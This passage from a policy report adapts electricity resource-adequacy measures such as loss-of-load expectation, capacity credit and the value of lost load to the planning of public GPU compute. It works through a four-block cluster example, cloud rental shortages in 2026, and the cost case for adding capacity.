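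### Why no real year looks like the average

The chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent could mean two things. Demand might move between the three levels from day to day, in which case nearly every year would have between 45 and 75 shortage days. Or demand might stay at one level all year, without the planner knowing in advance which one. The LOLE is 60 days in both cases, but in the second, hardly any year would have close to 60 shortage days.

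| Demand settles at | Shortage days, four blocks | Unserved GPU-hours, four blocks | Shortage days, five blocks | Unserved GPU-hours, five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 GPUs | 5 | 66,000 | 0.4 | 5,000 |
| 3,500 GPUs | 68 | 940,000 | 8 | 109,000 |
| 4,500 GPUs | 365 | 6.1 million | 83 | 1.2 million |

People often misread averages of this kind. Stenclik, Stephen and colleagues point out in *Beyond Expected Values Evolving Metrics for Resource Adequacy Assessment* that a grid with a LOLE of three hours a year probably has no shortage in most years and perhaps a 30-hour one once a decade. A minister who hears "60 days a year" would likewise prepare for the wrong thing, because there is a 60 per cent chance that the cluster will have almost no trouble and a 10 per cent chance that it will be short every day.

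The second meaning fits public compute better. On a power grid, most of the variation within a year comes from weather and breakdowns. Heatwaves end and engineers repair power stations, so shortages usually last hours or days. If a government underestimates how many researchers will want GPUs, the shortage lasts until new chips arrive, which may take years.

Uncertain demand adds more to this cluster's shortage than breakdowns do. If the planner knew that demand would be exactly 3,000 GPUs, breakdowns alone would leave 127,000 GPU-hours unserved, 86 per cent less than with both risks. If the blocks never broke down but demand stayed uncertain, 438,000 GPU-hours would go unserved, 53 per cent less.

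Forecast errors also matter for power, as the Washington reactors showed, and they matter more as data centres spread. The *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) from NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, projects that PJM's unserved energy will rise from 3.5 parts per million of demand in 2027 to 65.5 in 2029. NERC attributes the change to rising demand forecasts, retiring plants and doubts about whether new ones will open in time. ERCOT (2026), which runs most of the Texas grid, expected to delay its three-yearly reliability assessment because it could not settle its demand forecast until mid-August.

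NERC classes an area as high risk if more than 0.002 per cent of its demand goes unserved. The cluster's 3.6 per cent is almost 1,800 times that. But a blackout does far more damage than a delayed training run, so a compute programme cannot simply copy the threshold from a power standard.

### Worst-case averages

Planners can describe bad years with a percentile, for example the number of shortage hours that only one year in twenty exceeds. Belgium has set limits of 20 hours for this 95th percentile and three hours for the average.

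Stenclik, Stephen and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid that would pass both tests and still be alarming. It has no shortages in 95 per cent of simulated years and 60 hours of them in each of the rest, so its average is three hours a year and its 95th percentile is zero. They recommend conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages all the outcomes beyond a given percentile. At the 95th percentile, this grid's CVaR is 60 hours.

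The four-block cluster has the same problem. Ignoring random variation in breakdowns within each year, 90 per cent of years have at most 68 shortage days. The worst 10 per cent have 365, with 6.1 million GPU-hours unserved. Adding a fifth block lowers the worst-case average to 83 days. A business case could report the worst-case average next to the ordinary average in one extra line.

Texas has written this approach into law. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Reliability Standard for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* requires the grid to average no more than one shortage in ten years. It also allows no more than 1 per cent of simulations to include a shortage that lasts 12 hours or longer, or one too large for the operator to manage safely with rotating power cuts. ERCOT's *Trending Topic Reliability Standard* (2024) explains that a single test may underestimate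 what the grid needs to withstand extreme events. But ERCOT warned in a presentation on the rule that avoiding every extreme event could require excessive investment.

The worst-case average depends heavily on the estimated probabilities. If the planner lowered the chance of 4,500 GPUs from 10 to 5 per cent and raised the chance of 2,500 by the same amount, the LOLE would fall from 60 days to 42, and the average for the worst tenth of years would fall from 365 days to about 216. Nobody can be confident whether 5 or 10 per cent is right. Stenclik therefore recommends stress tests as well, in which planners pick a plausible bad event and work out what would happen, without assigning it a probability. For the cluster, one test could be a year at 4,500 GPUs in which the storage system also fails for a week.

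### How often large GPU systems really fail

The example assumes 95 per cent availability, but the best public data gives a higher figure for single servers. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of records from Delta, a University of Illinois research machine with 1,168 GPUs. Each server was available 99.5 per cent of the time, or down for about seven minutes a day.

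That figure makes a machine that has to run large jobs look more reliable than it is. A block of 1,000 GPUs might have 125 servers with eight GPUs each. If each server works 99.5 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all 125 work at once only 53 per cent of the time. Two spare servers would raise the chance of having 125 working ones to 97 per cent. Cui and colleagues projected from Delta's recorded availability that larger systems would need much more spare capacity, between 5 and 20 per cent. Raising availability to 99.9 per cent would cut the spare capacity needed by a factor of four.

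Other reports agree that large systems fail often but differ on how much computing time is lost. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of running a 504-GPU cluster, cites 419 interruptions in 54 days on a system of 16,000 GPUs, or one about every three hours. IBM has reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If each repair took a week, even the higher rate would keep only about 1 per cent of the hardware out of service at any time. But *ReviveMoE* also mentions a large Meta model for which handling failures took up 56 per cent of training time.

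The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives an effective training uptime of 99 per cent on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. The operators achieved this partly by excluding machines that had failed before, which were more likely to fail again even after repair. A planner should count the excluded machines as unavailable, because the government has paid for them too.

More seriously, the outage table treats every breakdown as independent. Power planners inherited this assumption from the 1940s. *Redefining Resource Adequacy for Modern Power Systems* (Stenclik, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a 1947 table in which each power station fails 2 per cent of the time, and the chance of losing six of 18 at once is about one in a million. In Texas in February 2021, the same cold weather froze equipment and interrupted gas supplies, so many power stations failed together.

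GPUs in one building share power, cooling, storage and a network, so they can fail together. Delta had eight system-wide outages in the study period, none of them caused by faulty GPUs. The network caused three, the file system two, maintenance two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one.

In the four-block table, the chance of losing all four blocks is one in 160,000. If a shared fault also shut down the whole cluster 1 per cent of the time, the LOLE would rise only from 60 days to 63, but the unserved work would rise by 27 per cent, to about 1.19 million GPU-hours. A second site would help during such a fault, but a fifth block in the same building would not.

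### Work that can wait

So far, the calculation has treated any demand above capacity as lost, but much computing work can wait. A researcher whose training run starts on Thursday instead of Tuesday loses very little, so most of the 60 shortage days are arguably not real shortages.

The critic is right about breakdowns. Suppose demand is 3,500 GPUs and one block fails for three days. The cluster falls behind by 500 GPU-hours every hour and builds up a backlog of 36,000 GPU-hours. Once the block returns, the cluster has 500 spare GPUs and clears the backlog in another three days. If the operator runs jobs in the order they arrive, and the jobs fit neatly into the free GPUs, no job waits more than about ten hours.

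Suppose the forecast is too low and demand is actually 4,500 GPUs. That exceeds the cluster's average available capacity of 3,800 GPUs by 700, so the backlog grows by 16,800 GPU-hours a day and never clears. After a year it reaches 6.1 million GPU-hours, and a new job would have to wait 67 days. In general, a backlog eventually clears if average demand is below average available capacity, and otherwise grows for as long as people keep submitting work.

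These delays count as shortages only if they exceed the promised waiting time. If the operator promises to start every approved job within two weeks, and repairs take days rather than months, the shortages at 2,500 and 3,500 GPUs almost disappear. At 4,500 GPUs, the queue reaches two weeks after about 76 days, and every day after that counts as a shortage. Waiting roughly halves the first year's LOLE, from 60 days to about 29, and the unserved work, from 934,000 GPU-hours to about 486,000. If demand stayed at 4,500 GPUs for a second year, the queue would already be two weeks long on the first day, and waiting would no longer help.

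A real queue would not grow forever, because people give up or ask for less, and operators reject applications. A programme should therefore count worthwhile work it refused for lack of capacity as part of its shortage.

Operators can also change the number of shortage days without delivering any more computing. Stenclik describes a simulation of the Texas grid with three different rules for using the same batteries. The expected shortage ranged from 0.23 to 0.56 hours a year, but the unserved energy was 725 megawatt-hours under all three rules. Similarly, a cluster with 4,000 GPUs and demand for 4,500 could turn away one project in nine or give every project a ninth less than it needs, and the unserved GPU-hours would be the same. If a ministry judges an operator by the number of projects it delays, the result will depend partly on the operator's scheduling rule.

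### How heavy use lengthens queues

Even a cluster with enough capacity on average has queues, because jobs arrive at irregular times and vary in length. The standard formulas of queueing theory show how quickly waits grow as a machine fills up. For a machine that runs one job at a time, with random arrivals and widely varying job lengths:

average wait = average job length × use ÷ (1 − use)

Here "use" is the share of time the machine is busy. Waits are much shorter on a machine that can run many small jobs at once, because some job is usually about to finish. The table gives the average wait as a multiple of the average job length for a 4,000-GPU cluster, assuming all jobs need the same number of GPUs.

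| Use | Jobs of 4,000 GPUs | Jobs of 1,000 GPUs | Jobs of 100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 95% | 19 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| 98% | 49 | 12 | 1.1 |

At 90 per cent use, people with 100-GPU jobs would hardly notice the queue, but someone whose 1,000-GPU jobs run for three days on average would wait about six days for each one to start. An operator that had promised to start these larger jobs within a week would miss that deadline for 31 per cent of them at 90 per cent use, and for 9 per cent at 80 per cent use.

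This counts against the critic's objection. At a demand of 3,500 GPUs, the cluster is about 92 per cent busy once breakdowns are included. Its backlog always clears eventually, but its largest users would often wait more than a week. If a finance ministry wants public machines to be nearly full, large jobs will face long queues, so the ministry should see the expected waits alongside its utilisation target.

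Real clusters mix job sizes, so an operator should simulate waits from its own logs rather than rely on the formulas. It can then promise a different waiting time for each job size. It can also run urgent jobs first, such as processing a hospital's scans. If urgent work never needs more than 1,000 GPUs and can run on any block, it lacks capacity only when all four blocks are down at once, so its main risk is a fault that shuts down the whole site.

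## Counting owned, rented and borrowed capacity

So far, the operator of the four-block cluster has owned all its GPUs. National programmes usually combine owned, rented and borrowed capacity. Britain has added cloud access to its own supercomputers, and NAIRR relies partly on private companies. Adding up the GPUs from every source overstates what such a programme can deliver, because some may be unavailable when demand is highest. Power planners correct for this with a capacity credit, the amount of perfectly reliable capacity that would reduce shortage as much as a given source does. Applying this established electricity practice to compute is an adaptation.

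### How a wind farm gets its credit

Grid planners most often use a measure named effective load-carrying capability (ELCC). EPRI's *Resource Accreditation Methods* gives the steps:

1. Calculate the existing grid's LOLE, say 0.1 days a year.
2. Add the wind farm and calculate again. The LOLE falls.
3. Raise demand in every hour until the LOLE is back at 0.1.

A power source's effective load carrying capability (ELCC) is the extra demand the grid can serve at the same level of risk once the source is added. If a 100-megawatt solar farm lets the grid serve 50 more megawatts at the old level of risk, its capacity credit is 50 per cent. This report defines capacity credit by a closely related measure, which compares a source with perfectly reliable capacity and which EPRI calls equivalent firm capacity.

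A conventional power station mostly either works or doesn't, but a wind farm's output changes with the weather. In *Comparing Resource Adequacy Metrics and Their Influence on Capacity Value*, Ibanez and Milligan (2014) took the wind output for each hour and the hours around it, and treated the five values as equally likely. They then combined these with an outage table for the conventional plants. They matched 2006 wind data with 2006 demand data because the same weather affects both. Conventional plants generally had a credit close to 100 per cent, wind had much less, and solar was in between.

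These credits fall as a grid adds more of the same source. The first solar panels reduce the afternoon peak, so the riskiest hours move to the evening, when further panels produce little. Batteries that last a few hours can cover a short peak, but as a grid adds more, the remaining peak becomes too long for them to cover. They also need spare power to recharge. Solar panels and batteries together can earn more than the sum of their separate credits, because the panels shorten the peak the batteries must cover. EPRI therefore recommends recalculating credits regularly.

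### A contract that fails when demand peaks

Suppose the operator of the four-block cluster signs a contract for another 1,000 GPUs. The supplier delivers all of them when demand is 2,500 or 3,500 GPUs, but none when demand is 4,500, because its other customers want them too.

| Demand (GPUs) | Chance | Average shortfall without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 60% | 7.5 | 0.2 |
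| 3,500 | 30% | 107 | 7.5 |
| 4,500 | 10% | 700 | 700 |
| Weighted average | | 107 | 72 |

The contract reduces the average shortfall by 34.3 GPUs. The cluster is short 16.4 per cent of the time, so one perfectly reliable GPU would reduce the average shortfall by 0.164. This holds for up to 500 added GPUs, because the cluster is never short by less than that. The equivalent reliable capacity is therefore:

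34.3 ÷ 0.164 = 209 GPUs

The contract has a capacity credit of 21 per cent, even though the supplier delivers in full 90 per cent of the time. The next table shows the capacity credit the same 1,000 GPUs would have if they failed in other ways.

| When the extra 1,000 GPUs are missing | Average shortfall | Capacity credit |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 13 | 100% |
| At random, 5% of the time, like an owned block | 18 | 80% |
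| At random, 10% of the time | 22 | 59% |
| Half of them, whenever demand is highest | 22 | 60% |
| All of them, whenever demand is highest | 72 | 21% |

Two contracts that each fail 10 per cent of the time can thus have credits of 59 and 21 per cent. To tell them apart, the planner needs to know whether the failures coincide with high demand, as well as the supplier's availability figure. A guarantee of just 500 GPUs in the worst case would almost triple the weaker contract's credit.

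The owned block of 1,000 GPUs works 95 per cent of the time but counts as only 797 reliable GPUs, or about 80 per cent of its capacity. This is because the first 500 reliable GPUs cut the average shortfall from 107 to 25, while the next 500 cut it only to 13, and a failure removes all 1,000 at once, including the more valuable half. Power planners often skip the full calculation and multiply a plant's capacity by the share of time it works, which would credit the block with 950 GPUs. EPRI considers that shortcut reasonable for a large grid with many plants that fail independently, but a four-block cluster is very different from such a grid.

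The first contract provides 209 reliable GPUs, but a second one on identical terms would add only 14 more, because both fail in the same case.

The credit also depends on the measure of shortage. The contract cuts the LOLE from 60 days to 38. Adding fewer than 500 reliable GPUs would not remove any shortage days, while adding 500 would cut them to 8, so by this measure the contract is worth up to 50 per cent. Raising demand, as in the ELCC method, until the average shortfall returns to 107 gives 33 per cent. Ibanez and Milligan found that the choice of measure made little difference on the large grid of the western United States. It makes a large difference for a small cluster, so a planner should state the measure alongside the credit.

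### Cloud GPUs in the shortage of 2026

Whether the example contract is realistic depends on how cloud providers behave when demand for GPUs is high. Customers can rent on demand, paying by the hour without booking, or reserve chips for a fixed period. Both became harder in early 2026, in different ways.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, surveys rental prices every month. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, the usual on-demand price of an H100 was $2.20 to $3.00 an hour from October 2025 to January 2026. From February to April, the firm listed on-demand H100s as sold out. Its composite H100 price, which blends several parts of the market, was $2.82 in January and $2.80 in March, so a planner who watched only that price would have missed the shortage.

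SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that providers seldom change their on-demand prices, so the chips run out before the price rises. Customers who already had on-demand GPUs also kept them. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, a small order for a national programme, half the providers it asked had none left. One-year contract prices rose much sooner, from $1.70 an hour for an H100 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

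SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it benefits from interest in a tight market. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described much the same problem at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. He said in October that AWS had sold out for 2026 and largely for 2027, although it keeps some capacity back for on-demand customers, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) noted that users still reported trouble getting on-demand machines, including those without GPUs, from AWS and other providers.

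On-demand prices did rise later in the year. The hourly rent for an H100 rose 22 per cent in a month, to $3.28 in September, according to Jeong (2026) on the Korean news site iNews24. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal.

AWS also sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks. Customers pay upfront for a period of a day to several weeks and can book up to eight weeks ahead. AWS cut the price three times in 2024 and 2025. In January 2026 it raised the price of a server with eight H200s from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour in most regions, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. A second rise, of about 20 per cent, followed on 1 July, the Miami Herald reported. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* then listed the server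 at $47.76 an hour, 38 per cent above the price before January. AWS told ITPro that it would not raise its on-demand prices, so when on-demand chips run short at AWS, customers will find them unavailable rather than more expensive.

For a public programme, a shortage of chips to rent matters far more than a price rise. Suppose the operator has a fixed budget for 1,000 rented GPUs, and the price rises 38 per cent whenever demand is highest. The operator can then rent about 725 GPUs in the worst case, and the credit is 78 per cent, almost as good as for an owned block. If the provider has no chips to rent out, the credit falls to 21 per cent. A finance ministry could cover the price rise with a contingency fund, but money set aside for on-demand GPUs would not have solved the shortage in February 2026.

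A long reservation avoids most of this if the government signs it before the shortage. Its credit is then close to that of an owned machine until it expires. After that, the government would compete with customers who renew early. SemiAnalysis found some customers extending H100 contracts to 2028 at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. New contracts also became more demanding. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) quotes Aran Khanna, whose company insures such commitments, as saying that access to Nvidia's B300 chips takes a two-year commitment with 25 to 30 per cent paid upfront.

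### Older chips, partners' machines and donations

Each source of public compute has its own way of failing when demand is high.

| Source | What could remove it when demand is high |
|---|---|
| Owned chips | Breakdowns and site-wide faults, which are mostly unrelated to demand |
| Older owned chips | A surge in work that needs newer chips, or a decision to switch them off |
| On-demand cloud | Other customers taking the last chips, or a price the budget can't cover |
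| Reserved cloud | The contract expiring during a shortage, or a government order against foreign customers |
| A partner country's machine | The partner's own users, or a change in its export rules |
| Donated private capacity | The donor's right to withdraw, or paying customers who want the same chips |

Operators may retire older chips too soon. Suppose an operator has 1,000 chips that each do half the work of one of the cluster's GPUs, and that the whole block works 95 per cent of the time. The block is worth 475 reliable GPUs. That is 60 per cent of the value of a new block with twice the computing power, because the older chips supply the first 500 GPUs of a shortage. Both figures assume that the waiting jobs can run on the older chips. SemiAnalysis notes that some very large models run best on the newest systems, which link many chips closely together, while H100s can still be the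 best value for training. If the older chips were no use for any of the extra work in the highest-demand case, they would be worth only 185 GPUs.

Sharing a machine with another country, like running a power line to a neighbour, helps when the two countries are short at different times. Suppose two countries each own a four-block cluster, face the same uncertain demand and lend each other their idle GPUs. Without sharing, their average shortfalls add up to 213 GPUs. If demand in the two countries is unrelated, sharing cuts the total to 54, or by 75 per cent. If demand is always at the same level in both, sharing cuts it only to 159, or by 25 per cent, because the partners can cover each other's breakdowns but not each other's surges. California had this problem in August 2020, when a heatwave covered the whole western United States and California's neighbours needed their own power.

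AI demand in different countries probably tends to rise together, as electricity demand does in a heatwave. SemiAnalysis attributes the surge of early 2026 to coding agents and image and video generators, which spread across borders quickly. But researchers' demand also depends on national grants and training programmes, so the benefit of sharing capacity probably falls between the two figures. Partners could narrow the range by comparing their logs.

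A state can plan on the EuroHPC time that it allocates itself much as it would on an owned machine, subject to breakdowns. It can't count on a fixed share of the EU-wide half, because its researchers have to compete for that time and will win less of it in a year when applications rise everywhere. Relying on a single large machine also means that a fault at one site would affect all the countries that use it.

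Donated capacity is hardest to count because a company gives up little by donating idle chips when they are plentiful, but could sell the same hours when chips are scarce. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Unless the donor has signed a commitment for a fixed number of GPUs over a fixed period, a cautious planner should assume that the donation will end in the highest-demand case and give it a credit of about 21 per cent, like the contract in the example.

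### Renting against owning

Some governments may conclude that they can rent whatever compute they need, partly because building takes so long. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting a data centre from approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, and two to three years in most of the other countries they studied. A machine has a credit of zero until it is finished. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, a programme for very large computing clusters, and a year later nobody had started building one.

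Renting was also cheaper for anyone who waited. According to SemiAnalysis, the usual price of a one-year H100 contract fell from $2.65–3.30 an hour in late 2023 to $1.45–1.95 in October 2025. A public programme is tiny compared with the world market, so a government that wants 1,000 GPUs and will pay well above the going rate can probably find them even when supply is short, though perhaps not in one connected block.

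One reason to own chips is that on-demand GPUs have sold out in some months. Another is that the chips are concentrated in the United States. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, and the EU had less than 5 per cent. For much of the world, renting therefore means relying on American companies and law. A later White House order like the June 2026 one against foreign users of Anthropic's models could also cover rented chips.

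Owning chips reduces this dependence less than it seems to. A government that buys American chips needs permission to import more, so export rules can block expansion or replacement, though they are much less likely to stop machines that are already running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that no democracy can build enough alone and that allies should pool their resources. Pooling would help with politics and supply chains, but in a worldwide surge in demand all the allies would want the same chips, as in the case where sharing cut the shortfall by only a quarter.

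Reliability depends on whether anyone else can take the GPUs away when demand peaks, and ownership is only one way to prevent that. A firm reservation at a data centre inside the country would have nearly the same capacity credit as an owned block, while on-demand access to the same data centre would have much less. Most governments would probably do best with a mixture of owned or firmly reserved GPUs for the work they have promised to run and on-demand GPUs as an extra. Renting GPUs at another site also protects against a fault that closes the government's own building.

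The two sides disagree mainly about how likely a market shortage is to coincide with a national shortage. If the planner expects a 50 per cent chance that on-demand GPUs will be unavailable when the cluster's demand is highest, the credit is 39 per cent instead of 21. There is little evidence for any figure, because the 2026 shortage is a single episode that followed about two years of falling prices.

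EPRI describes a shortcut for wind and solar farms, in which planners average a farm's output over the hours when the grid is most at risk. A compute operator could cheaply adapt this method by trying to rent the same number of GPUs every week, based on what its users need, and recording whether it succeeded and at what price. The success rate in the cluster's busiest weeks would be a better first estimate of the on-demand credit than the provider's advertised availability.

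## Deciding how much shortage to accept

The four-block cluster will run short on about 60 days in an average year, and planners need a standard to decide whether that is too many. Most North American power planners use a rule of thumb whose origin nobody can fully trace. British officials worked out their standard from the cost of a power station and the harm of a power cut, and a compute planner can adapt their method.

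### One day in ten years

Most North American grids aim for a loss-of-load expectation of 0.1 days a year, or "one day in ten years". This allows a shortage of any length on one day in every ten simulated years. Stenclik calls the rule's origins "nebulous". They trace back to articles from the 1940s by Calabrese, an engineer at the utility Consolidated Edison. Calabrese proposed a different figure, writing in 1950 that one day in about 50 years should be satisfactory. That figure counted only the shortages left after the operator had lowered the voltage to reduce demand. Without that step, it was equivalent to about one day in 5.6 years. Calabrese also wanted planners to adjust the figure to local conditions, but most of the continent adopted a single one. Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011), whom Stenclik quotes, think the rule has lasted partly because customers rarely complain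 about the reliability it gives them.

Planners in the Pacific Northwest accept at most a 5 per cent chance of a significant shortage in any year. The origin of this threshold is also obscure, and according to *A Probabilistic Method to Assess Power Supply Adequacy for the Pacific Northwest* (Fazio, 2011), people often ask about it and never get a proper answer. It seems to date from the first half of the twentieth century, when planners decided to tolerate power cuts only once in 20 years. They didn't specify whether that meant one power cut or one bad year with several. The region's planning council chose the second meaning, because the region's main risk is a lack of water for its dams, which can last for months.

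A limit on bad years suits public compute better than a limit on days of shortage, because underestimating demand affects the whole year. But whether a system meets the limit depends on what counts as a shortage. In one case that Fazio studied, the chance of a bad year was 36 per cent without standby supplies and 4 per cent with 28,800 megawatt-hours of them. A compute programme could likewise make a failing cluster meet its limit by lengthening the promised waiting time, without adding chips.

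The main criticism of these thresholds is that they ignore cost. In another of Fazio's cases, the region needed 2,000 megawatts of new gas plants to cut the chance of a bad year from 21 to 5 per cent. A planner cannot tell from the 5 per cent threshold whether the last few hundred megawatts were worth the money.

### Britain's three hours a year

The British method compares the cost of new entry with the value of lost load. The first is the yearly cost of adding one more unit of capacity, and the second is the cost to users of one unit of unmet demand.

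Suppose a grid is short of power for three hours in an average year, and someone adds one kilowatt that always works. For most of the year the extra kilowatt makes no difference, because customers already have all the electricity they want. During the three short hours, it supplies three kilowatt-hours that customers would otherwise have gone without. Therefore:

value of one more kilowatt = hours of shortage a year × value of lost load

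Planners should add capacity for as long as this value exceeds the cost of new entry. Each addition reduces the hours of shortage, so the next one is worth less. The best stopping point is where the two are equal:

hours of shortage to accept = cost of new entry ÷ value of lost load

The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) puts the cost of new entry at £47.18 a year per kilowatt and the value of lost load at £16,950 per megawatt-hour, or £16.95 per kilowatt-hour:

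47.18 ÷ 16.95 = 2.78 hours a year

The cost is for a simple gas turbine, the cheapest kind of plant to build for occasional use, financed at 7.5 per cent over 25 years. The value of lost load comes from a London Economics survey, which gave £10,290 for households and £35,490 for small firms. Officials left out large industrial customers, assuming that they could cut their own use when power was scarce. The three-hour standard depends on these choices, and other reasonable assumptions give anything from 0.9 to 6.4 hours. European Union countries put their own figures into the same formula, and Stenclik lists standards from 1 to 15 hours.

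The formula can also show what cost of lost power a given standard implies. If a typical shortage on an American grid lasts three hours, a standard of one shortage day in ten years allows 0.3 hours of shortage a year. At Britain's cost of new entry, that standard makes sense only if a lost kilowatt-hour costs customers about £157, nine times the British average.

Britain's legal standard is still the three hours of expected shortage a year set by *The Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014*, as an expert panel confirmed in 2026. But the law only requires ministers to take the standard into account, and they have consistently bought more capacity than they need to meet it. In 2024 the grid operator recommended a purchase that would leave only about 0.1 hours of shortage in its central forecast. The panel warned in the UK government's *Panel of Technical Experts Report* (2024) that this might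 be criticised as increasingly risk-averse. In 2026 the operator added a 0.4-gigawatt premium to its recommendation for 2027/28, to keep purchases as cautious as before. The panel wants ministers to review the standard and its two inputs, which are more than ten years old, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026).

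The panel also found a mismatch between how Britain defines a shortage and how it values one. In British law, a shortage begins when the operator has to take emergency action, which customers usually don't notice, but the value of lost load apparently measures the harm of cutting them off. A compute programme would make the same mistake if it counted every late job as a shortage and then valued it as though the job had never run.

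### Testing a fifth block

Using this formula for compute is an adaptation. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $2, including the chip, building, power and staff, so that one GPU costs $17,520 a year. The four-block cluster is short 16.4 per cent of the time, or 1,437 hours a year. One more GPU that never failed would pay for itself if a lost GPU-hour were worth more than:

17,520 ÷ 1,437 = $12.20

The operator has to buy GPUs in blocks of 1,000, however. A block sometimes breaks down, and users need its last GPUs less often than its first. A fifth block would cost $17.5 million a year and prevent about 778,000 unserved GPU-hours:

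17.5 million ÷ 778,000 = about $22.50

The fifth block therefore pays for itself only if a lost GPU-hour is worth more than 11 times what a GPU-hour costs. Repeating the calculation for the blocks before and after it shows how quickly the case for more capacity weakens.

| Block | Unserved GPU-hours it prevents in a year | Pays if a lost GPU-hour is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 2.63 million | $6.65 |
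| Fifth | 778,000 | $22.50 |
| Sixth | 136,000 | $129 |

Because the gaps are wide, the planner often needs only a rough estimate of what a lost GPU-hour is worth. Any value between $22.50 and $129 leads to the same choice of five blocks.

If the operator promises to start jobs within two weeks instead of immediately, unserved work in the first year falls to about 486,000 GPU-hours. A fifth block would prevent nearly all of that, but the threshold rises to about $36.

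The assumed $2 is also below current prices. In mid-October 2026, an index of H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the fifth-block threshold would be about $31 and $40, respectively. For Nvidia's newer B200, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $9.52 an hour in late November. That price implies a threshold of $107, though each B200-hour also does more work.

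Prices have also been unstable. 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily, 2026) reported in November that H100 rents had risen nearly 60 per cent in a year, which some analysts attributed to tighter credit. Yet The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. A ministry should therefore run the test with quotes it has received itself, and repeat it before signing.

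### Work that fills idle chips

The $22.50 threshold is calculated by attributing the whole cost of the fifth block to the shortage it prevents, which leaves out the value of any other work its chips could do. About 7.5 million of the 8.3 million GPU-hours the block would deliver in a year would be free for low-priority work, such as experiments that the operator can pause whenever an approved project needs the chips.

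Power planners make a similar correction when they calculate the net cost of new entry, which subtracts whatever a new plant earns or saves outside shortages. (Britain's £47.18 is a gross figure.) For the fifth block:

threshold = ($17.5 million − 7.5 million × value of a low-priority GPU-hour) ÷ 778,000

| Value of a low-priority GPU-hour | The fifth block pays if a lost GPU-hour is worth more than |
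|---|---|
| $0 | $22.50 |
| $0.50 | $17.70 |
| $1.00 | $12.80 |
| $1.50 | $8.00 |
| $2.00 | $3.10 |

If low-priority work were worth more than about $2.32 an hour, the block would pay for itself without preventing any shortage.

The existing four blocks have about 7.9 million idle GPU-hours in an average year, and low-priority jobs would use those first. The fifth block would get such work only if users had well over that much of it. An operator whose chips sit idle today should therefore use the $22.50 threshold, and a lower one only after it has shown that it can keep its present chips busy.

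### What a lost GPU-hour is worth

The value of a lost GPU-hour depends mostly on the work it delays. Suppose a doctoral student costs a university $60,000 a year and can do nothing useful while waiting for a training run. A month's wait then costs $5,000, or $5 per GPU-hour if the run needs 1,000 GPU-hours and $50 if it needs 100. Most students can read or write in the meantime, so the real loss is smaller.

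A hospital could lose much more. If one GPU-hour is enough to check 100 scans that would each take a doctor five minutes, a doctor would need more than eight hours to replace it. For someone testing the safety of an AI model before its release, a few days' delay may do little harm, but results that arrive after the release may be nearly useless. Most of the benefit of such a test also goes to people who never applied for compute.

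The hospital's high value does not justify a fifth block, though. If urgent jobs run first, the hospital hardly ever waits, and the extra work a fifth block would make possible is the least urgent in the queue. The test should use the value of that work, because an average across all users would be too high. British officials used an average because it is hard to know whom a power cut will hit. A computing centre chooses which jobs wait, so it can use the value of those jobs instead.

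Surveys are the usual way to estimate the value of lost load, and the results depend on the question. London Economics asked customers how much they would pay to avoid a power cut and how much they would accept to put up with one. The second question produced higher figures, probably because people feel that a reliable supply already belongs to them. Officials used the higher figures. The gap could be much wider for free compute, because a student with no budget can offer nothing to avoid a delay but could ask for any sum as compensation.

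The energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed charging electricity companies £6,000 per megawatt-hour for power cuts, far below the survey's figure of about £17,000. Ofgem thought a very high charge would be too risky for the companies, and the government was already planning separate payments to encourage new power stations. A charge can therefore be sensible for running a market even if it is far below what customers lose.

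Rental prices for GPUs have a similar limitation. A rent of $2.74 is what buyers pay when they can get a chip, not what a project loses when it can't. But rent caps the loss for work that can move elsewhere. If users can rent a replacement for $3.53 an hour, losing a public GPU-hour costs about $3.53 plus the trouble of moving, however valuable the research. A government could rent all 778,000 missing GPU-hours at that price for about $2.7 million, less than a sixth of the yearly cost of a fifth block.

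The main reasons to buy the fifth block are therefore that some work can't move to rented chips, such as research on confidential medical records, and that rented chips might be sold out in a high-demand year, as on-demand H100s were for some months in early 2026. If neither applies, the ministry should keep a rental budget instead.

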